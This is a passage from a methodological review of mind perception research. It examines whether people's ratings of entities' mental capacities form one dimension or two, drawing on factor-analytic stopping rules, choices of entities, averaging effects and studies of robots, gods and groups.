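The next table compares the two rules for questionnaires of different lengths. The last column shows the largest share the first component can take and still leave enough for the broken-stick rule to keep a second.

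| Capacities | Second component's share needed, eigenvalue rule | Second component's share needed, broken stick | Largest first component that leaves room for two, broken stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7% | 24.2% | 75.8% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 20.3% | 79.7% |
| 18 | 5.6% | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 8.2% | 91.8% |

In all four of the 2022 studies, the first component was larger than the limit in the last column. Even the smallest, 79.69% in Study 3, exceeded the 75.8% limit for six capacities. So the rule could not have returned two dimensions, however neatly the rest of the variance divided into thinking and feeling. It returned one dimension in all 500 bootstrap samples, but that result follows almost automatically from the size of the first component and is not additional evidence.

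Tests of the rule's accuracy have had mixed results. Cangelosi and Goriely report that it tends to underestimate the number of dimensions, but that in one comparison it gave the right number for three of four artificial data sets and was among the two most accurate methods. Wang, Kornblau and Coombes (2018), in *Decomposing the Apoptosis Pathway Into Biologically Interpretable Principal Components*, describe the software that the 2022 studies used. In their simulations, the broken-stick rule did best when there were 96 objects. They then tried the rules on measurements of 33 proteins in 511 leukaemia patients. The broken-stick rule gave one component, and other rules gave from one to 31. They settled on six, the answer from a rule that had done well in their simulations when there were few objects. They then sorted the proteins into six groups, three of which matched groups that biologists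 already knew.

### Small dimensions in the shadow of a large one

A dominant dimension can hide a smaller one, an effect that Dobriban and Owen (2017) call shadowing in *Deterministic parallel analysis*. They think it is common in real data. In finance, for example, many share prices rise and fall together, which can hide smaller groups of shares that move in their own way. In educational tests, overall ability can hide smaller dimensions.

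Shadowing affects parallel analysis and any similar rule that gets its benchmark by shuffling each column of the data, as the rnd-Lambda rule did in 2022. Shuffling the hunger column reorders its ratings but keeps their spread, from the very low ratings given to rocks to the very high ratings given to people. Most of that spread came from the general dimension. In the shuffled data it counts as noise, which raises the benchmark that the second component has to exceed.

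A shuffling rule would have found one dimension in the 2007 survey too. The survey's table has only 13 characters, so at most 12 components can have any variance. The total variance is 18, so the eigenvalues of those components average at least 1.5, in the real table and in every shuffled one. The second-largest eigenvalue in a shuffled table will normally be well above that average, but in the real table it was 1.46.

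Dobriban and Owen's remedy is deflation, which means subtracting the first component from the data before testing for the next. Doing this to the 2007 data leaves 2.15 units of variance. The second component accounts for 1.46 of these, more than twice as much as all the later components together. This is not a formal test, but chance would be unlikely to concentrate so much of the remaining variance in one component.

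Deflation can also keep too many factors. Dobriban and Owen thought the basic version did so on genetic data, and they raised its threshold. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, argues that the deflated version still suffers from shadowing. He simulated data with twelve equally strong factors, and data in which one factor was six times as strong as the rest. In the second case, the dominant factor raised the noise level in the shuffled data. He proposes replacing the ratings in each column with their ranks before shuffling. His simulated tables had 200 columns, so it is unclear how well the method would work with six or 18.

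Some rules avoid the problem by comparing the second component only with the ones after it. Bartlett's test sets the first component aside and checks whether the remaining eigenvalues could all be equal. Another rule, rnd-F, divides each eigenvalue by the sum of the later ones. In the invented example with six capacities, that ratio for the second component is 0.56 divided by 0.20, or 2.8, far higher than in shuffled data. The four rules that Tzelios and colleagues ran but did not report were Bartlett's test, two variants of it, and rnd-F.

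In the simulations by Wang and colleagues that led to the omission, Bartlett's test and its variants performed worst, and rnd-F did less well than expected. But those simulations used tables of 24 or 96 objects by 100 or 400 measurements. An earlier simulation by Pedro Peres-Neto and others used tables of 9 or 18 by 30 to 100, closer in size to the students' tables of 40 entities by six or nine capacities. In that simulation, rnd-F was among the most successful rules and Bartlett's test was only a little below the best. The omission may have been reasonable, but it removed the rules most likely to detect a small second dimension.

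The seven rules based on Auer and Gervini's method are harder to dismiss. Whether that method favors two dimensions over one at a given penalty depends only on how unequal the second and later eigenvalues are, so a large first component does not rule out two. In the invented example with six capacities, the method would estimate two dimensions for penalties up to 3.1, one for penalties from 3.1 to 7.8, and zero above that. Reasonable rules could differ on whether the run of 3.1 for two dimensions counts as long compared with the run of 4.6 for one.

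The rules rarely disagreed about the students' ratings. Apart from the t-test rule, which Wang and colleagues also found was often far from the true number, nearly all of them gave one dimension in nearly every bootstrap sample. This suggests that the leftover variance in those ratings was less neatly organized than in the example. This agreement is better evidence for one dimension than any result from the broken-stick rule.

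### The case for taking the first component as the finding

Someone who believes in one dimension could accept all of this and still argue that the dispute over stopping rules concerns only the small amount of variation left after the first dimension. The loadings from the 2007 survey imply an average correlation of about 0.87 between any two of the 18 capacities, so a character's place on the general dimension would be an excellent one-number summary of it. Gray and colleagues wrote that their findings revealed "not one dimension of mind perception, but two", without adding in that sentence that one of the two, before rotation, was eleven times the size of the other.

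Another possibility is that the second component is an artefact. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 sets of answers to survey questions that all measured a single dimension. When they analysed the answers with the usual methods, they very often found more than one factor. This was more likely when there were more questions, and when some questions were much easier to agree with than others. When questions differ in this way, factor analysis tends to separate the easy ones from the hard ones, even though they all measure the same dimension.

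The contrast in the 2007 survey could be of this kind. Hunger and fear are easy to attribute, since even a frog has them, while self-control and morality are hard. If people have one scale of mind, on which hunger comes early and morality late, a linear method might split the early capacities from the late ones, and the split would look like a second dimension. Two things count against this explanation. The 2007 scores were averages over many pairwise comparisons, whereas the simulations used individual answers on a five-point scale, so the risk may be quite different. Also, on a single scale, an entity with a great deal of self-control should have hunger as well, but respondents in 2007 gave God much agency and little experience.

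The stopping rules are also too inaccurate to settle whether there is one component or two. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the most accurate rule, rnd-Lambda, missed the true number of components by an average of one. The error might be smaller in mind perception, because the true numbers in the simulations were often larger than two.

Tzelios and colleagues say that including more capacities might change the structure. The invented example shows that, under the eigenvalue rule, adding capacities could increase the number of dimensions without any change in how people judge minds. A longer questionnaire that yielded two dimensions by that rule would therefore not be enough to refute their finding. The results would also have to show that the second component explained a larger share of the variance, or that it separated entities in a way that mattered for something else.

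### The same six capacities in both sets of data

The number of capacities affects the eigenvalue rule, but it does not fully explain why the 2007 survey and the 2022 studies differ. The survey included all six capacities from Study 3 and all six from Studies 2a and 2b. The published loadings let us estimate what the survey's eigenvalues would have been if respondents had rated only either set of six. The estimates below are ranges because the loadings cover only the first two components, and the later ones could add as much as 0.2.

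| Capacities | First eigenvalue, 2007 | Second eigenvalue, 2007 | First eigenvalue, students | Second eigenvalue, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six in Studies 2a and 2b | 4.7 to 4.9 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 5.0 (2a), 4.9 (2b) | at most 1.0 (2a), 1.1 (2b) |
| The six in Study 3 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 4.8 | at most 1.2 |

The last column shows the variance that remains after the first component. The second eigenvalue must be lower than this, because the other four components account for some of that variance. Tzelios and colleagues report in their conference abstract that the second eigenvalue was below 1.

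By the eigenvalue rule, the 2007 ratings would thus have given two dimensions even with six capacities. The second component's share rises from 8% to at least 18% with either set of six, because the 12 discarded capacities include most of those that load about equally on both factors, such as consciousness, pride and thought. The broken-stick rule, which requires a share of 24.2%, would still give one dimension. In the invented example, shortening the list left the share almost unchanged because every capacity was typical of its kind.

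The first component is nearly the same size in both sets of data. In 2007 nearly all of the remaining variance went into the contrast between feeling and self-control, and in 2022 somewhat less did. The difference may be small, perhaps 1.2 against 0.9, but these values fall on either side of the conventional cut-off of 1, and neither the choice of stopping rule nor the length of the questionnaire can explain the difference. The methods also differed, since the 2007 survey asked website visitors to compare 13 entities and the 2022 studies asked students to rate 40 or more.

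## Does the answer depend on which entities are rated and how the ratings are pooled?

All the rules researchers use to count dimensions rely on correlations between ratings, and those correlations depend on which entities researchers include and whether they average the ratings over people. Either choice can turn a weak correlation between ratings of thinking and feeling into a strong one, even if nobody changes their view of any entity.

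### How rocks and adults create a common dimension

Suppose people rate eight entities for agency and experience on a scale from 0 to 100, with these invented results.

| Entity | Agency | Experience | Contribution to the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 40 | 5 | 276 |
| Dog | 45 | 85 | −51 |
| Infant | 20 | 80 | −837 |
| Corporation | 75 | 20 | −809 |
| Rock | 3 | 3 | 1,963 |
| Chair | 3 | 3 | 1,963 |
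| Adult | 95 | 95 | 2,273 |
| Teenager | 90 | 95 | 2,039 |

Across the robot, dog, infant and corporation, ratings of agency and experience correlate at −0.51. The corporation is rated highest on agency and low on experience, and the infant is rated the reverse. Adding the rock, chair, adult and teenager raises the correlation to 0.60.

The last column shows why. To compute a correlation, one multiplies each entity's distance from the average agency rating by its distance from the average experience rating, adds up the products, and rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1. An entity above average on both, or below on both, has a positive product. The rock is so far below both averages that its product outweighs the negative products of the dog, infant and corporation combined.

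| Entities on the list | Correlation | Share of the first component | What the first component measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, dog, infant, corporation | −0.51 | 76% | Agency minus experience |
| The same four, rock and chair | 0.20 | 60% | Agency plus experience |
| The same four, adult and teenager | 0.26 | 63% | Agency plus experience |
| All eight | 0.60 | 80% | Agency plus experience |

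One dimension dominates in both the top and bottom rows, with nearly the same share of the variance. In the top row it runs from things that feel to things that think, but in the bottom row it runs from no mind to full mind. Including entities at one extreme is enough to make the correlation positive, but it is strong only when both extremes are included.

Neither list is wrong, and a single scale from no mind to full mind describes the eight entities fairly well. But people with separate concepts of thinking and feeling would rate the four added entities the same way.

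### The institutions on the 2022 list

A defender of the one-dimension view can reply that the 2022 studies also included harder cases. Tzelios and colleagues included God, Google, Siri and four institutions, which people might credit with thought but not feeling, and one component still dominated.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because seven such entities among 40 can have little effect on the overall result. Suppose students had given all seven the corporation's ratings from the invented example, and the 12 animals the dog's ratings. Suppose also that the 11 entities with the least claim to a mind (the other non-animals, the dead and brain-dead people, the egg and the foetus) got the rock's ratings, and the remaining ten humans got the adult's. Agency and experience would then correlate at 0.65, and the first component would account for 83% of the variance. This is within the range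 of the 2022 results, even though 19 of the 40 entities would have clearly lopsided minds. The institutions would also rank above the rocks and below the animals, as they did in Study 3.

The calculation shows only that a first component of about 80% is compatible with a sharp split for the entities in the middle. It doesn't show that the students saw the institutions that way. Siri and Google ranked below a tree, so the students probably gave them little of either kind of mind. Recomputing the correlations from the public data without the objects and the healthy adults would be a better test.

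### Two entities against 21

Weisman and colleagues ran nearly the same study with a short and a long list of entities. In their Study 1, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities. In Study 4, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities on the same 40 capacities. These entities ranged from a stapler and a car, through fish, dogs and chimpanzees, to a human adult. Both samples came from the same online labour market in the same few weeks.

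Multiplying any two capacities' published loadings on each factor and adding up the products gives an estimate of how strongly the capacities correlated.

| Pair of capacities | Beetle or robot | 21 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger and remembering | −0.23 | 0.50 |
| Hunger and telling right from wrong | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Hunger and self-restraint | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Pain and working toward a goal | 0.11 | 0.44 |
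| Hunger and doing computations | −0.70 | −0.15 |
| Hunger and fear | 0.76 | 0.84 |

When the only entities rated were a beetle and a robot, people who said their entity could feel hunger tended to say it couldn't remember things, largely because the beetle gets hungry and the robot has a memory. With 21 entities, ratings of the same two capacities were positively correlated. All the correlations in the table rose, as in the invented example, and those between feeling and thinking rose most.

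However, Weisman and colleagues found three factors with the 21 entities, the same number as with the beetle and the robot. The wider range of entities strengthened the common dimension, but the smaller distinctions remained. This counts against the idea that the variety of entities alone explains why the 2022 studies found one dimension.

Ratings also split into more than one dimension when the list of entities is shorter and includes no objects. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, asked only about humans and gods. Their two North American samples, of 186 and 202 people, produced the familiar two factors, agency and experience. Their Fijian samples produced three, the extra one concerning social relationships, so the answer can depend on who is rating as well as what they rate. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* covers an even narrower range of entities,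 human infants and children at different ages, as rated by American adults. Bodily sensation separated from cognition and control in every solution the researchers examined. That makes sense if people think a newborn can already feel hunger but will need years to learn self-control.

### What averaging removes

The other choice is between an entity-level analysis, which uses averages, and a rating-level analysis, which uses individual answers. A person's rating of a dog's memory is the dog's average memory rating plus that person's difference from that average. An entity-level analysis keeps the average but loses nearly all of the individual differences.

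Let B be the variance of the entity averages and W the variance of people's departures from them, the same for both capacities. Let r_B be the correlation between the two capacities' averages, and r_W the correlation between the departures. If everyone rates every entity, the correlation in the individual answers is

(B × r_B + W × r_W) / (B + W).

Averaging over n people replaces W with W/n. Suppose that B and W are both 3, r_B is 0.8 and r_W is 0.2. The individual answers then correlate at 0.50, but averages of 40 people's answers correlate at 0.79. If six capacities all followed this pattern, the first component would account for 58% of the variance in the individual answers and 82% in the averages of those same answers.

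Averaging raises the correlation between two capacities when people's disagreements about one poorly predict their disagreements about the other, so that r_W is lower than r_B. But if students base every answer about a dog on how much they like dogs, r_W could be higher than r_B, and averaging would then lower the correlation.

Averaging removes some variation that comes from carelessness, and researchers who want to know how entities differ are right to remove it. But the rest of what it removes is real disagreement. One person may think that fish feel pain but remember nothing, and another that they remember a good deal but feel nothing. If equal numbers of people held each view, fish would get middling averages for both pain and memory. That would place them halfway along a single scale of mind, even though nobody had rated them that way.

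The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes a real case of this from research on choice. When Liew and colleagues sorted participants into six clusters by their choices, none of the clusters looked like the average participant. Nobody has shown that averages of mind ratings mislead to this extent, but given this example, it is risky to infer an individual's concepts from them. Tzelios and colleagues averaged the ratings before counting dimensions, so their conclusion about how individuals conceptualize mind rests on an analysis that left out the differences between individuals.

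### Comparing entities or comparing capacities

Weisman and colleagues make a related objection to the 2007 survey. Each person in that survey judged only one capacity, so someone judging fear did not have to think about how fear relates to memory. The averages may show that characters who rank high on joy also rank high on pain, but this is evidence about the characters and doesn't show that people think of joy and pain as closely related. Countries might likewise rank similarly for dentists and for broadband without anyone thinking that the two have much in common.

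They therefore reversed the task. Each participant in Studies 1, 2 and 4 thought about one entity and rated it on all 40 capacities, so that correlations would show which capacities people attribute together. Study 2 repeated Study 1 with new people. In Study 3, each person rated the beetle and the robot side by side, to test whether comparing them changed how the capacities grouped. It didn't, and all four studies gave three factors.

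The reversed task also had more than twice as many capacities as the 2007 survey, which could have explained the extra factor. To check, Weisman and colleagues reran the 2007 task, with its 13 characters and averaged comparisons, once with the original 18 capacities and 248 people, and once with their own 40 and 549 people. Both versions gave two dimensions close to agency and experience, so the longer list was not enough to produce a third. The researchers attribute the difference to the task.

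Their conclusion is reasonable, but "the task" covers several changes. Between the 40-capacity version of the old task and their Study 4, they switched from comparisons to ratings, from averages to individual answers, and from 13 entities to 21. We can't tell from the two studies which of these changes mattered. They interpret the results to mean that people have two frameworks, one for comparing beings and another for organizing what a mind can do, and that neither is a faulty version of the other.

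The argument applies only partly to the 2022 studies. Students in the by-entity format considered the capacities together, but averaging their answers discarded most of what those answers could have shown about that.

### Malle's individual ratings

Malle's results contrast most clearly with the 2022 studies. In his Study 1, 148 undergraduates each rated one of 16 agents, including a human adult, a rabbit, a robot of the year 2050, a city council and a large company. They rated 28 statements about their agent, such as "can feel joy", on an eight-point scale from definitely not true to definitely true. Malle analysed the 148 sets of answers without averaging them by agent, and parallel analysis indicated three components.

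| Component | Typical capacities | Share after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and Mental Regulation | shame, values, deliberating, choosing | 25.1% |
| Affect | hunger, pain, anger, joy | 22.7% |
| Reality Interaction | perceiving, knowing, remembering, communicating | 15.6% |

Malle gives the total as 67.3%, although the listed shares add up to 63.4%. When he let the components correlate, Affect correlated at 0.21 with Moral and Mental Regulation and at 0.18 with Reality Interaction. The latter two, which together cover agency, correlated at 0.42. People who saw an agent as having a rich emotional life were thus only slightly more likely to see it as having a good memory or a conscience. A single score combining all three components would capture about 52% of their variance, compared with a possible minimum of 33%.

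This is far from the 80% to 85% in 2022, but part of the gap comes from the statistical method. The shares in the table understate how large a general component would have been before rotation. Some capacities also load on more than one component, which accounts for some of the overlap between components and so lowers the correlations between them.

Malle's exclusions may also have contributed slightly to the split. He dropped ten people whose answers spanned no more than one point on the scale, presumably because he thought they had not tried. But it is sensible to give nearly uniform low ratings to an entity with no mind and nearly uniform high ratings to an adult, and such answers are the clearest examples of a single dimension. Still, ten people out of 160 are too few to explain much of the gap.

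A more general worry about this design is that people who rate one agent on dozens of similar statements may give similar answers just because the wording is similar. Critics have long complained that analyses of personality ratings merely show which words have similar meanings. Malle replies that the items within his groups are only mildly related in meaning. For example, planning and feeling shame are not synonyms, yet they fell into the same component. His reply is persuasive for the division between feeling and thinking, but less so for small groups of near-synonyms such as hunger and thirst.

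His later studies used fewer agents and more capacities. In Study 2, 415 people each rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 capacities, and three components explained 65.2% of the variance. In Study 4, 304 people rated an adult, a two-year-old, a home robot or a military robot, and three components explained 71.1%. Another 159 people in Study 4 said which capacities they would like a robot to have, and their answers were interpretable only with five components. Positive and negative feelings fell on separate components, perhaps because many people would like a robot to feel grateful but few would want it to feel angry.

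### Studies with only a few entities

In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (2016), Takahashi, Ban and Asada asked 500 Japanese adults to rate seven entities on the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey. The entities were an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god. Two components had eigenvalues above 1, accounting for 63.4% and 12.3% of the variance.

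Takahashi and his co-authors named the larger component Experience and the smaller one Agency, but the loadings suggest that the larger one is a general dimension of mind. All 18 capacities load positively on it, from 0.62 for memory to 0.89 for consciousness. The smaller component contrasts planning (0.59) with hunger (−0.57). The unrotated results from 2007 show the same pattern, but with a larger general dimension.

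The participants also rated the same entities on 21 pairs of adjectives, such as cold and warm or irrational and rational. Again, one large component explained much of the variance (55.1%), and every pair loaded on it in the same direction. A smaller component (14.3%) contrasted rational and ethical with biological and natural, and a third (4.9%) barely reached an eigenvalue of 1. A general dimension and a smaller contrast can therefore appear even when participants aren't asked about mental capacities.

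In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, 48 people played a game for money against a human, a robot and a computer, and then rated each of them. Experience accounted for 43% of the variance and Agency for 19%. These must be the shares after rotation, because the eigenvalues correspond to 53% and 12%. The robot scored higher than the human on Agency and lower on Experience, so these partners resemble the invented list without its rocks and adults. Differences in opposite directions on the two factors can hardly explain why the larger eigenvalue still accounted for more than half the variance. That probably came from the players, some of whom gave higher ratings than others overall.

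*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* goes furthest in this direction, since everyone rated the same robot, George. In the first experiment, with 429 people, the researchers labelled the three groups of capacities experience, agency, and "emotion understanding and morality". When they limited the analysis to two groups, 13 capacities fell under experience and five under agency. The second experiment, with 677 people, produced the same two groups.

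There are two reasons to be cautious about the split between agency and experience in the ratings of George. First, half of the participants had read that he could detect and show emotions, and half that he could not. This made a large difference to the experience ratings, so the study's design partly created the split. Second, most people doubted that he could feel anything, while their agency ratings were near the middle of the scale, so the split could partly be the artefact of easy and hard questions that van der Eijk and Rose found.

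These three studies and the 2007 survey used much the same capacities, so we can compare how strongly the ratings correlated. The average correlations below are rough because they come from loadings, the largest eigenvalue or, for George, the reliability of the combined scale.

| Study | Entities | Ratings analysed | Average correlation between capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 13 | Averages | 0.87 |
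| Takahashi and colleagues | 7 | Individual answers | 0.61 |
| Game study | 3 | Individual answers | 0.51 |
| Harmed-robot experiments | 1 | Individual answers | 0.47 |

The correlations fall as the list of entities gets shorter, and they fall most between averaged ratings and individual answers. Both patterns are mathematically expected, although the studies also differed in country, rating scale and question wording. Among people rating a single robot, the correlation is still substantial, at 0.47. Differences between entities such as rocks and adults cannot have produced that correlation, so they are not the only source of a common dimension.

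### When the split appears

Bögemann and colleagues provide the best evidence on pooling, because they found two dimensions for entities and three for people in the same ratings. Averaging therefore reduced the number of dimensions in their data, but not to one. The next table lists pooling alongside the other conditions and shows which of them researchers have varied while keeping the rest of the study the same.

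| Condition | What happened to the split | Varied on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer list of entities (2 or 21) | Thinking and feeling correlated more strongly, but three factors remained | Almost; Weisman and colleagues kept the capacities and format but recruited new people |
| Institutions, God and Siri on the list | One component still dominated | No; Tzelios and colleagues included them in every study |
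| Only humans, or only humans and gods | Two or more factors | No |
| Differences between entities or between people | Two dimensions or three | Yes, by Bögemann and colleagues, but not with the 2022 ratings |
| Rating by entity or by capacity | One dimension in both formats | Yes; Tzelios and colleagues assigned students at random |
| One entity per person or two | Three factors either way | Almost; Weisman and colleagues used separate samples |
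| More capacities in averaged comparisons (18 or 40) | Two dimensions either way | Almost; Weisman and colleagues used separate samples |
| Capacities an entity has or ones people want in it | Three components or five | No; the groups in Malle's Study 4 also rated different entities |
| North American or Fijian raters | Two factors or three | No; the samples in Willard and McNamara also differed in religious tradition |

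## What could the single dimension be?

A first component is only a weighted sum of ratings, and researchers have to decide what to call it. "Mind" is one of at least five interpretations. Several could be true at once, but each implies something different about the ratings.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| People have a single concept of having more or less mind | Anything that changes an entity's perceived feeling changes its perceived thinking in the same direction |
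| People judge likeness to an adult human | Human-likeness predicts every capacity, and little is left to explain once it is known |
| People judge whether something is alive | Living things outrank non-living things on every capacity |
| People accurately report that capacities go together in nature | Ratings of thinking and feeling separate for entities that really have one without the other |
| People have response habits, such as letting a general impression colour every answer | People who like an entity rate it higher even on capacities that have nothing to do with being likeable |

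### Likeness to an adult human

People project more human mental states onto animals whose bodies and behaviour more closely resemble ours, according to a review by Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015). To test whether this resemblance is the single dimension, researchers need to measure human-likeness without including mental life. If "human-like" includes thinking and feeling as humans do, the explanation only renames the single concept of mind. Most researchers have therefore varied appearance.

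*The Tipping Point of Animacy* (Looser and Wheatley, 2010) blended photographs of dolls' faces with photographs of human faces. A face had to be about 65% human before people judged it to be alive. The tipping point was the same for judgments of whether the face had a mind, could form a plan or could feel pain. A single dimension would produce this result, but the blending made the faces look more human and more alive at the same time, so the study can't show which of the two mattered.

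In *Seeing Minds in Others*, Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016) added robots, blending a mechanical-looking robot head into a humanoid one, and the humanoid one into a human head, in steps of 10%. They asked 160 people online how alive each head looked, whether it looked as if it had a mind, and whether it would feel pain if it fell on hard ground, along with two questions about friends and conversation. Average ratings hardly changed as the mechanical head became more humanoid, and rose only when human features appeared.

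People seem to have first decided what kind of thing they were looking at, which is roughly how Martini and colleagues interpret the ratings. If people had simply judged resemblance, the ratings should have risen along the whole series. The researchers may have encouraged participants to categorize first by telling them that a human mind differs from an animal's or a machine's.

With a wider range of robots, human-likeness did make a difference. In *Wall-E vs. Terminator* (Giebeler, Wahn and Wiese, 2026), 300 people rated pictures of 251 robots, and the more human-like ones generally got higher ratings for both agency and experience. However, *Wall-E vs. Terminator* reports that experience ratings levelled off at medium human-likeness, while agency ratings dipped at around 75% human-likeness. If human-likeness were the single dimension, the two ratings could rise at different speeds, but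 neither should fall as human-likeness increased. The dip is therefore evidence against human-likeness as the single dimension, at least among robots.

One weakness of the study is its definition of experience. The project's website at TU Berlin counts sensing as half of experience, and defines sensing as being able to recognize something, especially by sight, hearing and the other senses. A robot with a camera can arguably sense in this way without feeling anything.

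In *Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024), 42 people played games while in a brain scanner against a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical robot and a computer algorithm. Participants attributed more mind to the more human-like opponents, but how social an opponent seemed mattered at least as much. The finding about seeming social came from exploratory analyses, and with only four opponents the two qualities are hard to separate.

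The students' ranking in Study 3 (2022) also fits poorly with physical resemblance to humans. A dead person has a human body but ranks third from the bottom, and a six-month foetus ranks below a cockroach. The dog ranks just above the chimpanzee and four places above the gorilla. A better test would collect ratings of human-likeness for the same 43 entities and measure how much of the first component they explain.

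### Being alive

The ranking is even harder to explain by life alone. Trees and bacteria are alive, but students ranked them below a university, a court of law and the United Nations. A yes-or-no judgment of life also can't explain why an elephant ranks so far above a cockroach.

People might think of life as a matter of degree, but the ratings that seem to show this are strange. *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?* cites a study in which university students rated words from 0 (inanimate) to 100 (animate). Giraffes and babies scored about 50, as did balls (49.2), snow (51.0) and computers (52.2). Nobody thinks a ball has as much mind as a baby, so the students were not rating what people rate in studies of mind perception. A fair test would have to ask people directly how alive each entity is.

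In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022) show that people can tell life from agency. They asked 11 people to name things with each of the 32 possible combinations of five properties: being alive, looking like an animal, having agency, being able to move and being unpredictable. The participants gave examples for 29 combinations. Other people then rated 300 images of these things, and an algorithm chose 128 for which the five properties were as weakly correlated as possible. The highest correlation between any two properties was 0.36, compared with 0.64 for images chosen at random.

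Nineteen new participants then rated how animate the 128 images were. Being alive and having agency explained more of the variation in these ratings than the other properties did, and each explained some that no other property did. The study did not include feeling among its five properties, so it can't show whether life is closer to experience than to agency.

Judgments of patients who are alive but unconscious are another way to separate life from mind. Tzelios and colleagues cite *More dead than dead*, a 2011 article by Gray, Knickman and Wegner, which found that people attributed less mental capacity to a patient in a persistent vegetative state than to a dead person. If so, being alive did not lead people to attribute more mental capacity to the patient. Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd disputed this interpretation in 2016. The students in the 2022 study ranked a brain-dead person nine places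 above a dead one, although brain death differs from a vegetative state.

### Capacities that go together in nature

Perhaps people distinguish several kinds of capacity and correctly notice that the same beings tend to have them. Animals that feel pain can usually learn and remember as well, and rocks can do none of these things. The correlation in people's judgments would then reflect a real correlation between the capacities.

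On this view, people should rate thinking and feeling differently when an entity has only one of them, and they often do. They did so for the beetle and the robot in the study by Weisman and colleagues, and for God in the 2007 survey. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an earlier study of eight robots and voice assistants, in which participants gave every one of them more agency but less experience than a human foetus. A single dimension can't represent those ratings, because it would have to place each of them both above and below the foetus.

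The accuracy of the reports is harder to check. Scientists can test an animal's memory or self-control, but they have no agreed measure of how much a fish feels. They therefore know only partly what correlation accurate reports would show.

This explanation also makes the spillover test harder to interpret. Suppose people learn that an unfamiliar animal feels pain and then rate its memory higher. They might have a single concept of mind, or they might have two and reasonably infer that an animal with a nervous system can probably remember things. Experiments on machines are more informative, because people have less reason to expect feeling and planning to go together in a machine.

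### Response habits

Some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This habit can't explain the single dimension in 2022, because every student rated every entity. A student who added a point to each answer would have raised the averages for the rock and the adult equally, leaving the correlations between the entity averages unchanged. But it could explain much of the correlation among ratings of a single robot, where the only differences are between the people rating it.

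Another habit is agreeing with every statement. Takahashi and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of opposite adjectives, since neither end of such a scale means "yes". They still found a large general component, along with two dimensions that they called emotion and intelligence, which they matched to experience and agency.

A general impression of each entity is a more serious possibility. The two question formats in 2022 gave nearly equal results, so students probably didn't form the impression while answering, but they could have had it already. If liking or disliking controlled every answer, then when two people disagreed about an entity, one of them should have rated it higher on every question. Bögemann and colleagues found three dimensions in the differences between people, so a general impression can't be the whole explanation, though it could still have strengthened the correlations.

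The public data from 2022 would allow a sharper test. If students rated a murderer's hunger well below an ordinary adult's, dislike of the murderer probably affected their answers. The murderer's low overall rank doesn't show this, because low ratings for self-control and morality alone could have produced it.

### A single concept of mind

Studies of harm offer some support for a single concept. According to PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm*, participants attributed more mind to a corpse after reading that someone had harmed it. The increase for victims of harm covered self-control and planning for the future as well as the capacity to suffer. Being a victim requires the ability to feel but not the ability to plan, so the higher ratings for planning look like spillover from feeling. But sympathy could also have raised all the ratings, which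 would reflect a general impression rather than a concept.

*Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence on the other side. In the study, 117 students in Tokyo read about a university club and a food company. Half read that the members worked closely together and shared goals, and half that they worked separately. The students then rated the mental capacities of each group as a whole and of its individual members from 1 to 5.

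| Average rating | United club | Loose club | United company | Loose company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's agency | 3.54 | 2.40 | 3.85 | 2.62 |
| Group's experience | 3.24 | 2.58 | 3.18 | 2.65 |
| Members' agency | 3.36 | 3.88 | 3.43 | 3.64 |
| Members' experience | 3.60 | 3.74 | 3.59 | 3.58 |
| Members' recognition of others | 3.82 | 3.07 | 3.76 | 2.88 |

The united groups got higher ratings for both agency and experience, as we would expect if a single concept were behind both. But their members got lower ratings for agency and about the same for experience. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that one agent is enough to explain an action, so once the company has decided something, the employees seem to have decided less. Several beings can share a feeling without any of them feeling it less, so the members' ratings for experience need not fall.

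Recognition of others covers communicating and understanding other people's emotions and intentions. The researchers had expected these capacities to belong to agency. They did for the groups, but for the members they formed a separate factor, which rose as agency fell. The rise may not mean much, because the students had just read that members of the united groups often talked to one another. The separate factor is harder to dismiss. Willard and McNamara found something similar in Fiji, where agency split into one part about oneself and another about others.

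If people had only one concept of mind, they could not have attributed less agency to the members without also attributing less experience to them. But people could still have a broad concept of mind along with narrower concepts of thinking and feeling. Ratings alone can't show whether they do, for a reason that psychologists first worked out in research on intelligence.

### The parallel with intelligence

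In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a general factor, now called g. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can arise without a general cause. In his sampling model, the mind contains many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because they share some elements.

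Suppose there are N elements, each contributing one unit of variance. One test draws on a share p of them and another on a share q. The tests then have variances pN and qN, and on average they have pqN elements in common. Their correlation is therefore about

pqN / √(pN × qN) = √p × √q.

This is the product of two numbers, one for each test, which is the pattern a single factor produces. With shares of 81%, 64% and 49%, three tests would correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the same as fear, memory and planning in the first section's example of one factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. No analysis of the correlations could tell the two situations apart.

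In mind perception, the elements could be the cues people use, such as whether a thing has eyes, moves by itself, responds to touch or speaks. People would use some of these cues to answer a question about fear and others to answer a question about memory. Because these sets would overlap a lot, the ratings would fit one factor even though no cue is a measure of mind itself.

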